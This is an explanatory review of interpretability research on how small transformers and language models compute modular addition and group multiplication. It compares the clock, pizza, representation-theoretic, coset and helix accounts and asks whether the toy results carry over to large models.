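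A network can get clock logits from ReLU neurons without this correction. Wang and colleagues proved that a wide network with one layer of ReLU neurons adds correctly if each neuron receives waves in a and b with independent random phases, and the phase of its output wave is the sum of those two phases. Averaging over both phases removes the dependence on a − b. If the two phases are equal, their sum is twice the shared phase, as in the pizza network.

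The contrast between multiplication and absolute values is also less sharp than Zhong and colleagues suggested. In experiments by He and colleagues, a trained network still answered perfectly after they replaced its ReLU with a range of other functions. They concluded that what matters is the even part of the function, which treats x and −x alike. Squaring and taking absolute values are both even, and squaring a sum produces products of its terms.

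### One template for both

McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, which they model on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem makes it possible to recover a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the number 10 belongs to both groups.

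A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller moduli, but a single frequency still gives high scores to a group of candidates. In the worked sum, frequency 14 gave high scores to the right answer, 7, and to 15, 112, 23 and 104. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Adding the scores from several frequencies singles out the candidate that the groups share, and about log n randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a modulus n.

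As evidence, they found that the input to a neuron in the first MLP layer is close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product terms. This held across many training settings, for networks with constant attention, learned attention and no attention. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, many of the networks kept their full accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues described neurons with degree-2 polynomials, which contain products, while McCracken and colleagues described them with plain sums. The two descriptions can be reconciled because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' output, after ReLU, and McCracken and colleagues fitted the input. ReLU can turn a plain sum into something that contains products.

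The template itself is harder to test. In networks trained modulo 66, McCracken and colleagues found a preference for frequencies that share a factor with the modulus, and took this as evidence for the theorem's role. They found no such preference in 100,000 networks trained modulo 91, and took this as evidence that networks treat prime and composite moduli alike. An account that fits both results rules out little. It also allows clock and pizza to be different ways of carrying out the template. McCracken and colleagues accept this, and compare the two to programs that run the same search procedure with different data structures.

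### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and deny that the two architectures use different circuits. They consider neurons that receive a wave in a plus a wave in b. If the two waves have the same phase in every neuron, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency form a flat disc, which is the set of pizza midpoints. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If a Clock had already added the angles before the MLP layer, the inputs would form a circle, which is impossible for neurons of this kind.

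They then downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Models A and B and examined one frequency in each. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc. Model B, the standard example of a Clock, looked like a pizza at this stage. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice."

They also trained 703 networks of each architecture, according to the appendix, and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly. Neurons with equal phases respond most when a = b. Most neurons came close to this in both the transformers with constant attention and those with learned attention. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, the two kinds of transformer differed by 0.034, a small but statistically significant difference. Each differed by 0.17 to 0.20 from networks that received the two embeddings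 side by side, whose neurons had formed a torus.

Some of their other results fit the conclusion less well. With learned attention, a few neurons received product terms, and the appendix describes attention as a weak nonlinearity. The two kinds of transformer differed by 0.775 in gradient symmetricity, which the appendix calls a very strong difference. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures could sort every network correctly, but gradient symmetricity still detected a real difference in how the networks use their inputs. The appendix also concludes that both transformers are "far from vector addition," while the main text identifies their disc with vector addition.

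Later papers still use the old names. Nguyen's *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents Clock and pizza as two solutions to the same task, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the original network as using the Clock.

### What is left of the difference

The dispute is about how the network gets from two separate angles to their sum. It doesn't affect the circular embeddings at the beginning of the original account or the sum of cosines at its end.

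The original network may have partly used the pizza algorithm. Its attention heads form products at only two of the five key frequencies. At the other three, the variations in attention cancel and leave roughly equal weight on a and b, so the MLP layer should receive something close to their midpoint.

The fit of the clock formula can't settle whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. The formula would explain about 81 percent of the variance in a pure pizza signal at one frequency, and Nanda and colleagues measured 93 to 98 percent in the totals that the output matrix takes as input. Their network had therefore removed most of the dependence on a − b, but Yip and colleagues' network did much the same with constant attention.

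The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same algorithm. By McCracken and colleagues' definition, clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm because both combine groups of candidates in the same way. The signals entering the neurons of Models A and B also have the same shape, at least at the frequencies shown, but the two models' logits respond differently to changes in each input.

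Another factual question is whether attention ever finishes adding the angles before the MLP layer begins. The disc in Model B is good evidence that it doesn't in that model. But Nanda and colleagues never said that it did, since they attributed the products to attention and the MLP layer together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested only networks with modulus 59, so they didn't examine the original network's heads at frequencies 35 and 52, where attention does multiply.

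## Why did it become a showcase for interpretability, and how far does it carry over?

In their abstract, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks." They called the work a proof of concept for using such explanations to understand abilities that emerge suddenly in training. Part of the result's appeal was that nobody had designed or predicted the algorithm, which uses school trigonometry.

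In the same paper, Nanda and colleagues note that the task is simple and a single circuit solves it, while larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. They also note that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that restricted and excluded loss are specific to small networks on this task. They thought that extending the work to larger models would require automated analysis and progress measures that work across tasks.

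*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the modular addition result as a case in which a network moves from rote memorization to "principled understanding." This interpretation requires only that the network learn a general rule for addition, so it doesn't depend on whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which generate output by removing noise step by step, also learn a periodic structure for modular addition.

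In their November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues call grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. But they warn that nobody has shown that the quantitative conclusions transfer to large-scale language model training, which differs in the amount of data, weight decay and number of passes through the data. They also point out that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs is retrospective, since it depends, like restricted and excluded loss, on analyzing a finished network first.

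### From rotations to matrices

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members into a third. One member, the identity, changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects also form a group, called S₅, in which combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other. The order matters in S₅ but not for rotations of a circle, so angles alone can't represent these permutations.

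Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It replaces angles with a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by

$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right).$$

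The trace, written tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it is largest when the three matrices multiply to the identity, which happens when c is the correct answer. For modular addition, ρ(a) is the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by the angle $w_k a$, and the trace equals $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The Clock is therefore a special case, and its frequencies correspond to irreducible representations, which can't be split into smaller ones.

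Chughtai and colleagues tested the proposal by training a network with one hidden layer on S₅. Only two irreducible representations mattered in the finished network. The sign representation records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Their traces explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with an approximation built from these traces lowered the test loss by 70 percent.

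### Two explanations of the same network

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same type of network and the same task but found that the neurons responded to cosets, such as the set of 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 5. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1.

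Two permutations in a row move object 1 to place 5 only if the first moves it to some place m and the second moves the object in place m to place 5. A neuron can check whether the two values of m agree. For example, it might receive 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from one permutation, depending on m, and the same values with opposite signs from the other. If the values of m agree, the inputs cancel and the neuron is inactive. If the neuron is active, the combined permutation can't move object 1 to place 5, so the output weights favor the other answers. Tests for all 25 combinations of object and place together identify any permutation in S₅.

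ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a single neuron misses some mismatches and the network needs extra neurons with the signs reversed. Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which responds to a mismatch in either direction. Average loss over 128 networks fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹³, as their account predicts. Removing all the neurons that did not concentrate on cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

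Coset counting could also explain why the trace formula fit the logits. If a network counts how many cosets contain both the correct answer and a candidate, its scores correlate with the trace. As with the clock and pizza algorithms, the formula's match to the output did not establish how the network computed it.

### An attempt at reconciliation

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. The matrices of the standard representation permute five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs.

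This explains both earlier observations. The neuron's weights are combinations of a representation's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Because many permutations send a given vector to the same place, the neuron's input is constant across a coset, as Stander and colleagues found.

The account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others, which had been a puzzle. S₅ has a second representation with 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn it much less often than the standard one. Its smallest set of vectors has ten members instead of five, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

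Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each one into a program that uses a network's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful here only if it makes the calculation faster. The program based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which deviated from the explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors were missing. The program based on the coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network.

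A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the program may have made overly cautious assumptions. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and got results in the same direction. The interventions therefore support the coset explanation less than they had seemed to. Stander and colleagues had described their networks as completely reverse-engineered, while Wu and colleagues claimed to understand only about half of theirs.

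### Predicting the solution before training

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used the structure of the group to predict where training would lead. From the multiplication table of S₅ alone, they calculated two equally good sets of 16 dimensions, out of the 120 available to the embeddings, that would each be enough for a solution. Networks restricted to one of these sets generalized after a median of 150 steps, compared with 64,050 for unrestricted networks.

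Jeong and colleagues also restricted networks to dimensions that can't distinguish all the permutations. The sign representation, for instance, only separates S₅ into two sets of 60, so a network that receives only the signs can be right at most 1 time in 60. Accuracy in these experiments stopped at the ceilings they had calculated.

For modular addition, the same calculation gives the cosine and sine of a frequency. This gives a reason to expect waves before looking inside a network, and the original analysis had no such reason. But the calculation can't predict which frequencies will be the key ones, because with a prime modulus every frequency distinguishes all the numbers.

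### Multiplication as addition

Multiplication modulo a prime is also a group operation if we leave out zero. Earlier studies reported that networks trained on it use all frequencies rather than a small set of key ones. Nguyen showed that the networks only appear to use all frequencies because the numbers are listed in their usual order.

Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
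|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and get 5. The number with exponent 5 is also 5, which is correct because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Exponents wrap around after 6, so for 6 times 5 they add up to 8, which becomes 2, and the number with exponent 2 is 2. The exponent is called a discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication modulo 7 into addition modulo 6.

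Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 with the architecture and training settings of the original work. No frequency stood out in the embedding when the numbers were in their usual order. After Nguyen reordered them by their exponents as powers of 3, four key frequencies appeared: 2, 8, 47 and 56. In this order, 496 of the 512 neurons (96.9 percent) had more than 85 percent of their strength at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. Nguyen called the procedure the Discrete-Log Clock.

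The exponents add modulo 112, which isn't prime, so some frequencies distinguish fewer exponents than others. Frequency 56 shows only whether an exponent is even or odd, and frequency 47 is the only one of the four that gives every number its own position on the circle.

Nguyen found similar patterns for ten primes from 59 to 113 and for about 80 percent of the random starts tested at 113. The evidence that the network uses logarithms is good, but the evidence for the rest of the algorithm is weaker. Nguyen reports no ablations, and derives the sum of cosines at the output mathematically instead of fitting it to the network's logits. The neurons' activity also doesn't show whether they combine the angles by the clock or the pizza method.

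### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with many other things. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with between 6 and 8 billion parameters on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 percent.

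In all three models, a number's internal representation resembled a helix. It combined a straight line, along which the number increases, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. These periods suit decimal notation, whereas the key frequencies in the original network varied from run to run. The line distinguishes numbers such as 95 and 195, which fall at the same point on all four circles.

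Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this structure by giving a model a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing its internal representation of that number with a helix fitted to the right one. They measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer. The table shows the results for GPT-J at the most effective layer.

| What replaced the representation | Rise in the correct logit |
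|---|---|
| The model's actual representation of the right number | 8.34 |
| Fitted helix | 7.21 |
| Fitted circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The main directions of variation in the data, as many as the helix has | 6.13 |
| Fitted polynomial | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the representation hurt performance about as much as removing the whole representation. These results are good evidence that the models use the helix for addition. On three other tasks, though, including integer division, the helix worked less well than the main directions of variation.

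In GPT-J, attention heads mostly move the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only 1 percent of the neurons and replaced the others with their average activity, the model still completed 80 percent of the prompts. When they replaced the inputs of the important neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about 75 percent of its performance.

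They call this procedure the Clock. They suspect that the MLP layers use the trigonometric identities to turn two helices into one, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate this computation. Because the clock and pizza algorithms differ at this step, the evidence supports circular representations at the beginning and end of the calculation more strongly than it supports the Clock itself. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

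Nikankin and colleagues had offered a rival explanation in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). As Kantamneni and Tegmark summarize it, language models have no definite algorithm for arithmetic and rely on many heuristics, or rules of thumb, carried out by specific neurons. The two accounts may overlap, because a neuron whose activity repeats every 10 numbers tracks the last digit, and one could describe it either as part of a circle or as a rule about last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model combines.

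### How much can toy tasks tell us?

Stander and colleagues point out that work on toy tasks has succeeded largely because the networks learned clean circuits that matched the structure of the task. They could run every possible input through their own small network, and mathematicians had already worked out the theory of permutations. The analysis was still difficult, and they expect real models to be harder. If these advantages explain the successes, a complete account of modular addition is little evidence about whether the same methods can explain a language model. Nguyen's result adds to this concern, because the structure for multiplication became visible only when the numbers were put in the right mathematical order.

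Chughtai and colleagues tested universality, the idea that different networks learn similar solutions to similar tasks. They distinguish a strong version, in which the same circuits appear every time, from a weak version, in which networks share general principles but differ in the details. They found evidence against the strong version, because networks trained on the same group learned different representations, and in different orders. But they argued that the networks all followed the same general algorithm, so general principles found in small networks could still carry over.

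The later disputes weaken this answer, since Stander and colleagues rejected that general algorithm and Wu and colleagues revised it. But they also suggest another use for toy tasks: testing whether interpretability methods produce correct explanations before researchers apply them to models whose explanations can't be checked this way. Because Wu and colleagues knew exactly what their networks were supposed to compute, they could discover that their explanation failed for half of the networks.

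Some direct evidence also suggests that the general lesson about grokking applies to language models. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues of models that fill in missing words. The models developed attention patterns that follow grammatical structure before they improved on a grammar test, and suppressing these patterns delayed the improvement. As in grokking, an internal change came before a visible ability, although nobody had reverse-engineered the whole model.

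Full reverse engineering is now one aim among several. Barez and colleagues divide interpretability research into six directions. In one, "ambitious interpretability," researchers try to understand a model's mechanisms completely, while in "pragmatic interpretability" they look for safety interventions they can test on proxy tasks.
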